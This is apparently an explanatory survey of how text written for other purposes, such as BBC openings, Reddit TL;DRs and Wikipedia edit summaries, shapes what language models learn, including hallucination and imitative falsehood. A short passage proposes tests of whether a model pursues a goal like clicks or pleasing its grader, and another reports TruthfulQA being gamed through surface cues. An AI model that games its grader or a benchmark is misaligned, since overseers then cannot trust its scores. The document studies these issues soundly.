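# Training Language Models on Text Written for Other Purposes

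## How text written for one purpose becomes a training target for another

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by picking likely pieces one after another. Developers train it by showing it a great deal of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. People wrote much of this text for other purposes. A reporter was opening a news story, a programmer was making sure an old bug stayed fixed, and a Reddit user wanted advice about a date. Developers use the same text to teach a model a different task, such as writing faithful summaries or working programs. This raises the question of whether the writers' aims left marks on the text, and whether a model trained on it reproduces those marks where nobody wants them.

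*Found text* is text or code that people produced for their own reasons and that others later used as training data. *Collected text* is text that dataset builders asked or paid people to write. Many datasets pair a *source*, the input the model receives, with a *target*, the text it learns to produce from that input. When evaluators compare a model's output with a human-written target, that target is called the *reference*. The *intended task* is what the system's designers want the model to do, and the *author's purpose* is what the writer of a text was trying to achieve with it. Designers who commission text can write instructions that bring the author's purpose close to the intended task, but with found text any match between them is a coincidence.

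### How the pairs are mined

Mining works wherever two existing pieces of text are related in roughly the right way and a marker lets a program separate them. For example, articles on the BBC's news site open with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author, and the web page's code gives that sentence its own label. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used this label to split each of 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017 into a target, the opening sentence, and a source, the rest of the article. The resulting dataset, XSum, is for training models to state in one sentence what an article is about.

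In one of their examples, the opening sentence reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach. Once that sentence is split off, the article starts with the authorities explaining where "the incident" took place. The reporter wrote the second sentence to depend on the first, but in the dataset, the first serves as a summary of what follows.

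People who write long posts on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, often add a short version after the letters "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The post is the source, and the words after this marker are the target. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a collection of about 3 million such posts. They kept 123,169, choosing forums that a general reader can follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In one of these posts, a man describes an upcoming first date at the beach, and his TL;DR ends by asking for tips on what to bring and what to do.

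Forum answers take more work to turn into training data. On the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", users answer questions in terms meant to be simple enough for a child. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) gathered 272,000 questions and used the highest-voted answer to each as the reference. They wanted models to answer from evidence, but the forum provided none. For each question, they therefore searched a web archive for 100 relevant pages and combined passages from them into a document, averaging about 860 words, that the people answering had never seen.

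Each time an editor changes a Wikipedia article and fills in the comment box, Wikipedia records the change together with the comment. The comment, or edit summary, tells other editors what changed and sometimes why. Patrollers, the editors who watch for vandalism, often look at it first. In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) used the changed passages, before and after, as the source and the comment as the target. They started with edits made to the English Wikipedia in August 2023 and removed those that were made by bots, had been reversed by other editors, had blank or automatic comments, or came from people with fewer than 30 edits. About 127,000 pairs remained.

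In all four cases the writer's job and the model's job differ, by more in some cases than in others:

| Target | Author's purpose | Intended task |
|---|---|---|
| BBC opening sentence | Begin a story that the reader is about to read | Say in one sentence what the article is about |
| Words after "TL;DR" | Give other users the gist, often to get a reply | Convey the post to someone who will not see it |
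| Top-voted forum answer | Explain something simply to the asker, before an audience that votes | Answer the question from supplied web pages |
| Wikipedia edit summary | Tell fellow editors what changed, and justify it | Describe the edit from the changed text alone |

### How a model learns from them

The standard method is *likelihood training*, which means adjusting the model so that it gives the highest possible probability to the targets. For a source x and a target made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training pushes down this number, the loss:

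L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and the sum runs over the tokens of the target. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an important error, such as making up a fact, from the choice of one synonym over another. It also rewards the model for giving probability to every human example, including poor ones. A writer's wish to attract readers or satisfy a reviewer influences the words they choose, so it affects training just as the facts do.

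Likelihood training is still common. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), for instance, describes training a model for office-style work on about 15,000 records of multi-step tasks, with the loss computed only on the response tokens.

Researchers have also used found targets to evaluate model outputs. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the ROUGE metric, which scores a summary by counting the words and word sequences it shares with summaries written by humans. Suppose the reference is "a man and a child have been killed". The output "a man and a girl died" is true to the BBC article and shares four of the reference's eight words. The output "a man and a child have been rescued" is false but shares seven. When the reference is a found text, copying the original author's habits also raises a model's score.

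A *preference label* is a record that one text is better than another, either from a paid rater or inferred from something like votes. A *reward model* is a model that trains on preference labels and learns to give any output a score. For a source x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, Stiennon and colleagues minimized

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred text's score pulls ahead of the other's.

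*Reinforcement learning* then uses the scores to train the model. The model writes outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point, because a reward model's scores may be unreliable on text unlike the text it trained on. Their raters preferred the model's summaries to the Reddit users' own. The score need not come from a reward model. In programming it usually comes from running tests, and if developers wrote those tests for their own projects, found text is used again, this time to score the model's outputs.

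### Why builders used found text

Reusing existing text is attractive mostly because it is cheaper than commissioning new text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) commissioned new summaries for *SQuALITY*. They hired 11 freelancers and 7 undergraduates to read science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, write questions about them and answer the questions with summaries. Each round of writing took 40 to 120 minutes. The writers then ranked one another's work, and freelancers whose answers came first earned a $2.50 bonus. The process produced 2,000 summaries of 100 stories, at about $6 per summary.

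At that rate, one summary for each article in XSum would cost around $1.36 million. The actual cost would be lower because a BBC article is only about 430 words long. Still, collecting the BBC's sentences took little more work than writing a script.

Paid writers have their own purposes, including earning the bonus, but the ranking that decided the bonus used the designers' criteria: whether a summary answered the question correctly, included the relevant details and drew on several parts of the story. A BBC reporter had no reason to care about these criteria. Wang and colleagues say they commissioned summaries partly because audits found that 30 to 50 percent of XSum's targets contained facts the article did not support.

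Their results also cast doubt on ROUGE. On ROUGE's single-word version, the best model they tested scored 41.5 and human writers scored 46.6, which looks close. But human raters, using a scale of 1 to 100, gave the same model's summaries 28 and the human-written ones 91. Among the model-written summaries alone, ROUGE scores did not correlate significantly with the raters' judgments. Scores on a benchmark that pairs found references with ROUGE could thus rise steadily without indicating whether the summaries were any good.

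Mined data still became the norm in summarization. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (Dahan and Stanovsky, 2024) surveys 133 datasets in 104 languages and sorts them by why their summaries were written. The largest group, 43 percent, uses "distant" supervision, meaning text that wasn't written to summarize the source, such as headlines and the abstracts of scientific papers. Another group uses "natural" supervision, meaning real summaries written for other readers, such as study guides for students. Both count as found text here. Only 35 datasets contain summaries written for the dataset, and in a few of those, models wrote the summaries.

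These figures count datasets. Found text would look even more dominant if they counted pairs, because the datasets with human annotators are on average less than a tenth the size of the automatically gathered ones. About half of all the datasets draw on news, where headlines and opening sentences are easy to scrape. However, both Wang and colleagues and the survey describe XSum's legal status as questionable, since the BBC owns the articles.

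### Where found text enters training in 2026

Pretraining takes in the most text written for other purposes. In this first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. No one has to mine pairs of inputs and targets, because each document supplies both. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes each document as a dataset in itself, with every token serving as the label for the text before it. The team's training sources include Wikipedia, Hacker News, StackExchange and the web archive Common Crawl. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a mixture of 23.8 trillion tokens that is 40 percent web text and 35 percent code.

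Model-written text now makes up a large share of pretraining data. *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, put natural text first in pretraining to ground the model in real-world writing, but also included roughly 950 billion words of model-generated questions and answers based on existing documents. A year later, about 10 trillion of the tokens used for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic, and four of its six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data made for its models.

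Text that models write to replace found text still depends on human authors, because the models learned from found text and are often prompted with it. The K2 Team had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS invent programming exercises, each starting from a snippet of real Python code. Of these exercises, 73 percent ended with "Good luck!", and the team had to remove the phrase. The model most likely picked it up from people who set problems for contestants and had a reason to wish them luck, although the report does not trace where it came from.

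In two recent open recipes, preference data has moved further from found text. *Olmo 3* (2025) builds its preference pairs by setting a model's answer against a deliberately worse one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known set of conversations with human preference labels, for reinforcement learning. A publicly available reward model then scores the responses of the model in training. Neither recipe uses forum votes as labels at this step, but a ready-made reward model reflects the preferences in its own training data, whatever their origin. The old forum, ELI5, still gives its name to one of the three classifiers that grade web pages for *K2-Horizon*.

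In programming, records of past work can supply tasks for a model to attempt. Open-source projects keep public records of issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes) and pull requests (code changes that developers propose in response). *GLM-5* (2026), on the Chinese model of that name, describes collecting matched issues and pull requests and turning them into more than 10,000 environments in which a model can attempt the repair and have its work checked. The usual reward, as *SWE-World* (2026) defines it, is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

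Synthetic tasks are spreading here as well. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reviews work ranging from SWE-Gym, which built training environments out of real GitHub issues, to SWE-smith, which produces tens of thousands of tasks by planting artificial bugs in existing projects. Apart from the planted bugs, the SWE-smith tasks still use code that developers wrote to run their own software.

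## What it means for a model to learn an author's purpose

A mismatch between the writer's job and the model's job matters only if it changes what the model writes. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The authors of found text had purposes other than the intended task.
2. Those purposes left regular marks on the text.
3. Likelihood training reproduces the marks that a model can predict.
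4. Later training does not remove them.

If all four premises hold for some kind of text, a model trained on it will show *carry-over*, meaning that marks of the author's purpose will appear in its output where they do not serve the intended task. For example, a summary might end by asking the reader for dating tips. The premises may hold for some kinds of text and not others, and each faces an objection in principle.

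An author's purpose often overlaps with the intended task. A BBC reporter who opens a story well usually also says what it is about, and a Reddit user who wants good advice has reason to describe the problem accurately. The argument that a model carries the author's purpose over into the task therefore applies only where the two would lead to different words, and someone has to read the text to find those places.

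Writers' deviations average out when they go in different directions. If some writers are long-winded and others curt, a model trained on both ends up somewhere in between. But people who do the same job under the same incentives tend to deviate in the same direction, and more data only makes a shared habit easier to learn. For example, if every reporter leaves out the year because readers know it, the average article leaves it out too.

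One reply to the claim that training reproduces the marks of an author's purpose is that a model can use context to tell purposes apart. For example, a model that recognizes requests for advice could limit closing questions to those requests. Whether this works depends on how much the source reveals about why the author was writing, and on whether the training data includes text written for any other purpose.

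Finally, later training may override earlier training. Reinforcement learning can improve on found text, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues, but it can only act on what the raters or tests detect, and they miss some marks of the author's purpose.

### How likelihood training mixes purposes

Likelihood training reaches its lowest possible loss when the model produces each target as often as authors did when faced with the same source. Let p(y | x) be the share of cases with source x in which the author wrote the target y, and let q(y | x) be the model's probability for that target. The model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)], which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

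What the authors wrote depended on more than x. Let z stand for the author's purpose and c for the *hidden context*, meaning information that the author had when writing and that is absent from the source. Splitting p(y | x) by these two gives

q(y | x) = Σ over z and c of p(z, c | x) p(y | x, z, c)

The best predictor computes the probability of each purpose and hidden context given the source, then uses those probabilities to weight its predictions of what authors would write in each case. The formula does not include the purpose of the person who will use the model.

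Here is an invented example. Suppose radiologists write 60 percent of the reports in a dataset with an earlier scan of the patient at hand. In 80 percent of those reports they mention it, because the treating doctor wants to know what has changed. The other 40 percent of reports never mention an earlier scan. The model sees only the new image, and nothing in the image shows whether an earlier one exists. Its best probability of mentioning one is

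0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48

So 48 percent of its reports will contain something like "unchanged since the previous scan". The rate will be the same for first-time patients, who have no previous scan. None of the radiologists made a mistake. A larger model or ten times as many training reports would only bring the rate closer to 48 percent.

The model would do better if its source included whether an earlier scan existed. It could then mention one in 80 percent of the cases with an earlier scan and in none of the others. A less conclusive clue would help less. If visible surgical clips raised the chance of an earlier scan to 90 percent, the model would mention one for 72 percent of such images.

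These figures assume the system samples, meaning it picks each output with the probability the model gives it. Many systems instead always pick the most likely output, which can turn a habit of most authors into something the system does every time. Suppose 70 percent of the TL;DRs on some forum end with a question, and nothing in the posts shows which ones. A system that samples will end 70 percent of its summaries with a question, while one that always picks the more likely ending will end all of them that way.

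The same rule can also erase a habit. In the radiology example, reports are slightly more likely to leave out the earlier scan than to mention it, so a system that made this one choice by taking the more likely option would never mention it, even for returning patients. Real systems choose token by token, however, so wording also affects the result. If the reports without a mention open in dozens of ways, while nearly all those with one open with "Compared with", that opening may be the most likely single choice even though most reports don't use it.

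A similar calculation shows when reinforcement learning will leave a mark alone. With a score r and a penalty of strength β on drifting from the starting point, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, the best possible result of such training is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

q(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

If outputs score the same with and without the mark, the mark stays as common as it was. A rater who has never seen the patient's file cannot tell a correct mention of an earlier scan from an invented one and will score them alike. To bring the rate down from 48 percent to 1 percent, reports that mention a scan would have to score about 4.5β lower, and that penalty would also remove correct mentions. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows that the fourth premise depends on whether the people or programs doing the scoring can detect the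 mark and penalize it.

### Noise, false beliefs and conventions

A feature of the output counts as carry-over only if it is regular, stems from what the authors were trying to do, and fails to serve the intended task. Models also pick up other flaws from their training text that do not meet this test.

Random slips are the easiest to exclude. When a reporter types "teh" once, nothing in the source predicts it, so the model gives it very little probability, and choosing the most likely output removes almost all such slips. A common misspelling is regular enough for the model to learn, even though it served no author's purpose.

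False beliefs are harder to separate from purposes, because the model learns both in the same way. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term *imitative falsehood* in *TruthfulQA* for a false answer that has high probability on the model's training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on them. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant.

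Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. We would expect this from the mixture formula, since a model that predicts people's writing more closely also predicts more of their errors.

Odd phrasing might instead have caused the models' errors, since Lin and colleagues had kept 437 of the questions partly because GPT-3 got them wrong. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger models in the GPT-Neo/J family, which had not been used to choose the questions, also did worse than smaller ones. These results fit imitation better than trouble with phrasing,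 although Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses to do with meaning.

Truthfulness does not always decline with size. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 models from 16 families, none trained beyond the basic stage. In the Pythia family, truthfulness fell almost in lockstep as scores on a reasoning benchmark rose. In most families, however, the two began to rise together above a certain size, which ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Two families trained on curated data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no fall. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did worse than its smaller versions in 2021. The results for Phi and Qwen3 suggest that the choice of text matters, but Amin could not fully separate its effect from other changes in training.

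Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA need particular care. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the original version without seeing the questions, and the benchmark's creators replaced that version. Another audit, *judging by the cover*, separates true answers from false ones using six surface cues, such as whether an answer opens with a negation and how much it hedges. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers, and a person correcting a misconception has reason to begin with "No", so the benchmark may contain traces of its authors' purpose. This shortcut doesn't affect Lin and colleagues' main results, because people judged the models' full-sentence answers. Amin relied on public benchmark scores, which the shortcut may be more likely to affect.

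Someone who warns that breaking a mirror brings bad luck may sincerely want to inform the reader. The author's purpose then matches the intended task and only the belief is wrong, so the resulting error is not carry-over. Other TruthfulQA failures do involve purpose. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, and that a reasonable defense against a suspected vampire is to invite them in and stake them. Most people who wrote such things were telling stories they didn't believe. The model repeated them in answer to factual questions, so these errors are carry-over from the writers' purpose, which was to entertain.

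Genre conventions are features that readers expect of a kind of text, whoever wrote it. A radiology report usually describes the findings before the conclusion, and designers who want a model to write radiology reports will want it to learn that order. A convention becomes carry-over when it no longer works for the new reader. Reporters write that two people "have been killed" because the news is fresh. In a summary of an article from 2010, the same tense suggests that the deaths have just happened.

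### Copying a purpose and pursuing it

A model can learn to write text that reflects a purpose without having that purpose. Two Reddit users might post identical text asking what to bring on a beach date, one to get advice and the other, who has no date, to get votes. Training on either post would change the model in the same way, because the loss depends only on the tokens. If the two users wrote identical text all their lives, no amount of training on it could give a model one purpose rather than the other.

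In practice, the two users' writing would differ somewhere. The user who wants advice asks follow-up questions, while the one who wants votes reposts the story on a busier forum. A model trained on both histories could learn to predict both patterns, and a model that predicts a person with a goal well looks a lot like it has that goal itself.

Testing whether a model pursues a purpose or only copies the writing that served it requires a situation where the usual features of that writing no longer serve the purpose. For example, a model might have learned from headlines written as questions to draw clicks. Testers could give it evidence that questions draw fewer clicks than plain statements on a certain site. A model that only copies will keep writing questions wherever the topic resembles those in its training headlines, while one that pursues clicks will drop the questions and try other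 devices, including ones that were rare in its training text.

A single switch would be weak evidence of pursuit, since the model might just be treating the testers' remark as an instruction. The evidence is stronger if the model adapts in many unfamiliar situations without a hint about style, and finds new means when the testers block the old ones. The same design can test whether a model is trying to please its grader. Carry-over requires only copying, so a model that fails every test for pursuit can still copy a request to readers for dating tips.

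### What a model can infer about authors

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about purposes from text alone. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations influence what the models write. In his account, a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then produces words to carry it out. The model is trained only on the words, but inferring what kind of person is writing makes the next words easier to predict, so training rewards that inference.

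Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. No article was labeled with its author's type. After a small model was trained on the articles, 31 percent of those it wrote fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the model produced that type's statements 89 percent of the time.

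Similar evidence comes from real text. Andreas recounts an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017) in which a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing their star ratings. One unit in the model distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the model wrote. Andreas interprets the TruthfulQA results the same way. Introducing the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith" raised GPT-3's truthfulness from about 38 to 58 percent, and an introduction full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent.

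Andreas did not conclude that the model is an agent with intentions. The encyclopedia model can imitate authors who have coherent beliefs, but it has none as a whole because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. He also stressed that the experiments reveal only limited aspects of belief and intention, and that even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42 percent of the answers were wrong.

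These findings support the objection that models can tell purposes apart, within limits. The encyclopedia had several types of author, whose articles differed in ways the model could observe, but a mined dataset may have only one type. Every target in XSum is the opening of a news story, so XSum has no examples of the same article summarized for someone who won't read it. Professor Smith probably helped because GPT-3's training text included careful writers as well as careless ones. A model trained further on XSum may still have other ways of summarizing from pretraining, but the new training rewards it for not using them.

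A model can also represent an intention without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages whose senders wanted something either recognized or evaluated, such as a programmer proudly sharing a finished project. Simple classifiers could read the intention from the internal states of six models, and from versions that had only been pretrained. Yet three of the six did not act on it by default and would, for instance, respond to the programmer with a critique of the code. Although Kwon studied the intentions of users rather than those of the people who wrote the training text, the result weakens any assumption that a model that can tell two purposes apart will respond appropriately to each.

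Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that training on text alone cannot teach a model meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. Those intents concern things outside language, so text contains only one side of the relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by an undersea cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus learns to predict one person's replies so well that it can take that person's place. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply has often followed similar messages. The octopus fails when a bear attacks and the islander needs to know how to make a weapon out of sticks.

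Their argument covers only models trained purely on form, and they allow that some text supplies more than form. They note that a marker such as "tl;dr" might be enough to get a good summarizer started, and that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs, give partial access to what code means. In both cases, they say, the help comes from people, who declare what the marker stands for or equip the system to interpret the tests.

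One reply is that meaning leaves traces in which sentences people put together. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested an earlier theory of this kind, which predicts that if speakers avoid redundancy, a sentence that already follows from the previous one should be improbable. The probabilities that models such as Llama-2 gave to pairs of sentences could be used to tell, well above chance, whether one followed from the other. But on most of the tests, sentences that followed were more probable, the opposite of the prediction. Merrill and colleagues then searched books, news articles and reviews, and found that people repeat themselves far more than the theory allows. Among the redundant sentences, 44 percent restated an earlier point, sometimes for emphasis, and 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. Writers had reasons for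 this redundancy, and the models' probabilities seem to reflect it.

The argument about carry-over does not depend on who is right about meaning. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus understands nothing, but they grant that what it learns reflects the islanders' intents. One islander wrote "Cool idea, great job!" to be friendly, and the octopus carries it over into a reply to someone who wanted comments on a design.

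### Inferring purposes from what authors did

If designers could work out what each author was after, they might be able to correct for it. Robotics researchers study a related problem, which is how to infer a person's goal from the person's behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such behavior as a choice from a set of options C. The probability that the person chooses option c is

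P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ over c′ in C of exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The function ψ maps an option to what the robot would do, r is how much the person values that outcome, and β (not the penalty above) is how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose someone tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still has obeyed, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can therefore infer more about what the person wants by considering the instructions they could have given but didn't.

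Often nobody observes the set of options a person chose from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set can lead to worse inferences about the person's goal. This mistake is easy to make with found text. A BBC reporter writing an opening sentence chooses among ways to begin a story, knowing that readers will also see the next sentence. Using the opening sentence as a reference summary treats it as the reporter's pick from all possible one-sentence summaries, so a detail held back for the second sentence looks like one the reporter thought unimportant. Jeon and colleagues add that choosing one kind of feedback over another is also informative. A Wikipedia editor who leaves the comment box empty has made a choice too, but Edisum discarded those edits.

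It also matters whether the person was trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal person, who simply pursues the goal, with a pedagogic one, who acts so as to show a learner what the goal is. A robot can likewise assume either kind of person. They prove that the pairings rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. a pedagogic person and a robot that expects teaching
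2. a pedagogic person and a robot that expects literal behavior
3. a literal person and a robot that expects literal behavior
4. a literal person and a robot that expects teaching

The proof assumes only that each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, and that the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one with a robot that expects literal behavior.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on routes that 60 people took across grids of safe and dangerous tiles. Some knew that a learner would study their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The robot that expected teaching did worst with literal people, as the proof implies. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did no better than the robot that took their routes literally. One reason was that only 70 percent of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model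 better than the literal one.

Paid writers who follow a designer's instructions are somewhat like the pedagogic group. The writers of found text were not teaching anyone to do the intended task, so a system that treats their text as a lesson makes the worse of the two mistakes. It is worse off than the robot in these experiments, because even the literal person shared the robot's goal.

A model that predicts people's behavior better can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan constructed a case with two possible goals, three possible behaviors and nine observations. One model of the person made the observed behavior four times as probable as another model did. Yet when both models were used to infer goals from behavior, the better predictor gave the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, and the worse one gave them about 0.148. The worse predictor overstated how often people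 with one of the goals would show an ambiguous behavior, and this error happened to shift its inferences toward the true goals. Likelihood training selects for prediction, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that a model is getting better at identifying why people wrote what they did.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identify a more basic limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a goal R and a planner, which turns goals into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the behavior perfectly still cannot recover the goal, because every goal can be paired with a planner that produces the same behavior. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. A person who seeks R competently behaves exactly like one who seeks the opposite of R and gets everything backward, and the second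 description is barely more complicated than the first. They show that choosing between the two requires an assumption about how rational people are, which observation alone cannot supply.

The same ambiguity affects claims about authors. A reporter whose opening sentence leaves out the main fact of a story may have been summarizing badly or teasing the reader well. Evidence from outside the text can favor one explanation, such as a newsroom's style guide, what reporters say about their work, or what their editors reward. Tests on models also need an assumption about competence. A model that keeps writing question headlines after it is given evidence that they no longer attract clicks might be copying, or it might be pursuing clicks incompetently. To rule out the second explanation, testers need separate evidence that the model can use such information when its task requires it.

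## Context the model cannot see in news introductions and medical reports

A reporter writing the opening sentence of a story can draw on notes, interviews and other information in the newsroom. A radiologist describing a chest X-ray can often look at the patient's earlier ones. Dataset builders who turn such text into training targets seldom include this information in the source, so it becomes hidden context. Statements based on it become *unsupported content*, meaning statements in a target or an output that the source does not support, whether true or false. When a model produces unsupported content, researchers usually call it hallucination.

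Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish *intrinsic* content, which misuses material from the source, from *extrinsic* content, which adds material that the source lacks. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a member of Parliament whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say that Khan had held it. Another model wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the article contains no Nigel. The BBC's own opening sentence also had an extrinsic detail, the election year 2016, which the rest of the article never gives.

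### What BBC reporters add

The Goldsmith article names the winner in its opening sentence and then calls him "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", which is enough for someone who has just read his name. XSum removes the opening sentence to use as the summary, so some of the facts in the summary appear nowhere in the source text.

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens in 500 XSum articles, each with the reporter's sentence and summaries by four models trained on XSum. Three trained annotators read every summary and marked the words that the article did not support. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one word in common. Its last column gives the percentage that had unsupported content but that all three judged to be true.

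| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC reporters | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |

The reporters' summaries contained unsupported content about as often as the models' did, but the two differed in whether that content was true. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the reporters had their facts right and checked only the models' summaries. Annotators looked for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. Across the four models, about 93 percent of the summaries with unsupported content failed this check. The figure was 89 percent even for BertS2S, the only one of the four with pretraining on general text. The check was somewhat harsh, because annotators judged each sentence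 as a whole, so a sentence with a correct year and a wrong name failed.

The models had learned roughly how often a BBC opening adds details that are not in the article, and what kind, such as a first name, a party or a date. Reporters took these details from hidden context that differed with every story. The models had no access to that context, so, as the mixture formula implies, the best they could do was add a likely detail, whether or not it was true. For example, "Nigel" is a reasonable guess for the first name of a British politician in an article that mentions UKIP, whose leader at the time was Nigel Farage.

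The training targets don't explain every error. The models produced intrinsic content more than twice as often as the reporters, which suggests they had trouble understanding the article. The reporters' intrinsic content could also be harmless, as in Maynez and colleagues' hypothetical example of a reporter who writes "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them.

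Similar rates of extrinsic content do not prove that the models learned to add it from the reporters, either, because a weak model might invent details whatever it trained on. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*. They ran seven systems, none of which they had trained on BBC summaries, on 6,370 articles from XL-Sum, a later collection of BBC articles and the summaries their authors wrote. GPT-3.5 split each summary into separate facts and checked them against the article. On average, 69 percent of the facts in a BBC summary passed, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the seven systems.

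GPT-3.5 was an imperfect judge, and it was also one of the systems being judged. TextRank only copies sentences from the article, so all of its facts should have passed, but it scored 88 percent. By GPT-3.5's scores, the other systems were therefore about as faithful as plain copying. Gilhuly and Shahzad attribute the BBC's low score to its writers' purpose, which was to catch readers' interest and get them to read on rather than to summarize consistently.

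The additions also distort evaluation. Maynez and colleagues used a program to estimate which of the four models' summaries followed most clearly from each article. Always choosing that summary raised the share of summaries without unsupported content to 31.5 percent, from 26.9 percent for BertS2S alone, but lowered the single-word ROUGE score from 38.4 to 35.9. Part of the drop came from using the other three models, which had lower ROUGE scores. Still, a summary that leaves out facts only the reporter knew cannot match the reference's words for those facts.

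### How many news targets are defective

Other news datasets have the problem to different degrees. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 pairs from each of three. Besides XSum, they chose Gigaword, in which the target is a headline and the source averages about 30 words, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs whole articles with summaries of about 50 words. They gave each pair one label, the first on this list that fitted:

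1. **Incomplete or irrelevant:** the target breaks off, or has nothing to do with the source.
2. **Entity missing:** the target contains a name, date or event that is absent from the source.
3. **Evidence missing:** the names are all in the source, but the target relies on an idea that is not.
4. **Extractive:** the target copies words from the source, mostly in their original order.
5. **Paraphrase:** the target rewords or reorders the source, without any reasoning.
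6. **Inference:** writing the target takes some reasoning, such as working out that kidnapped seamen are hostages.

Labels 1 to 3 mark defective targets, and labels 4 to 6 grade the rest by difficulty. Tejaswin and colleagues found defects in 55 percent of the XSum targets, 44.5 percent of the Gigaword headlines and 18 percent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

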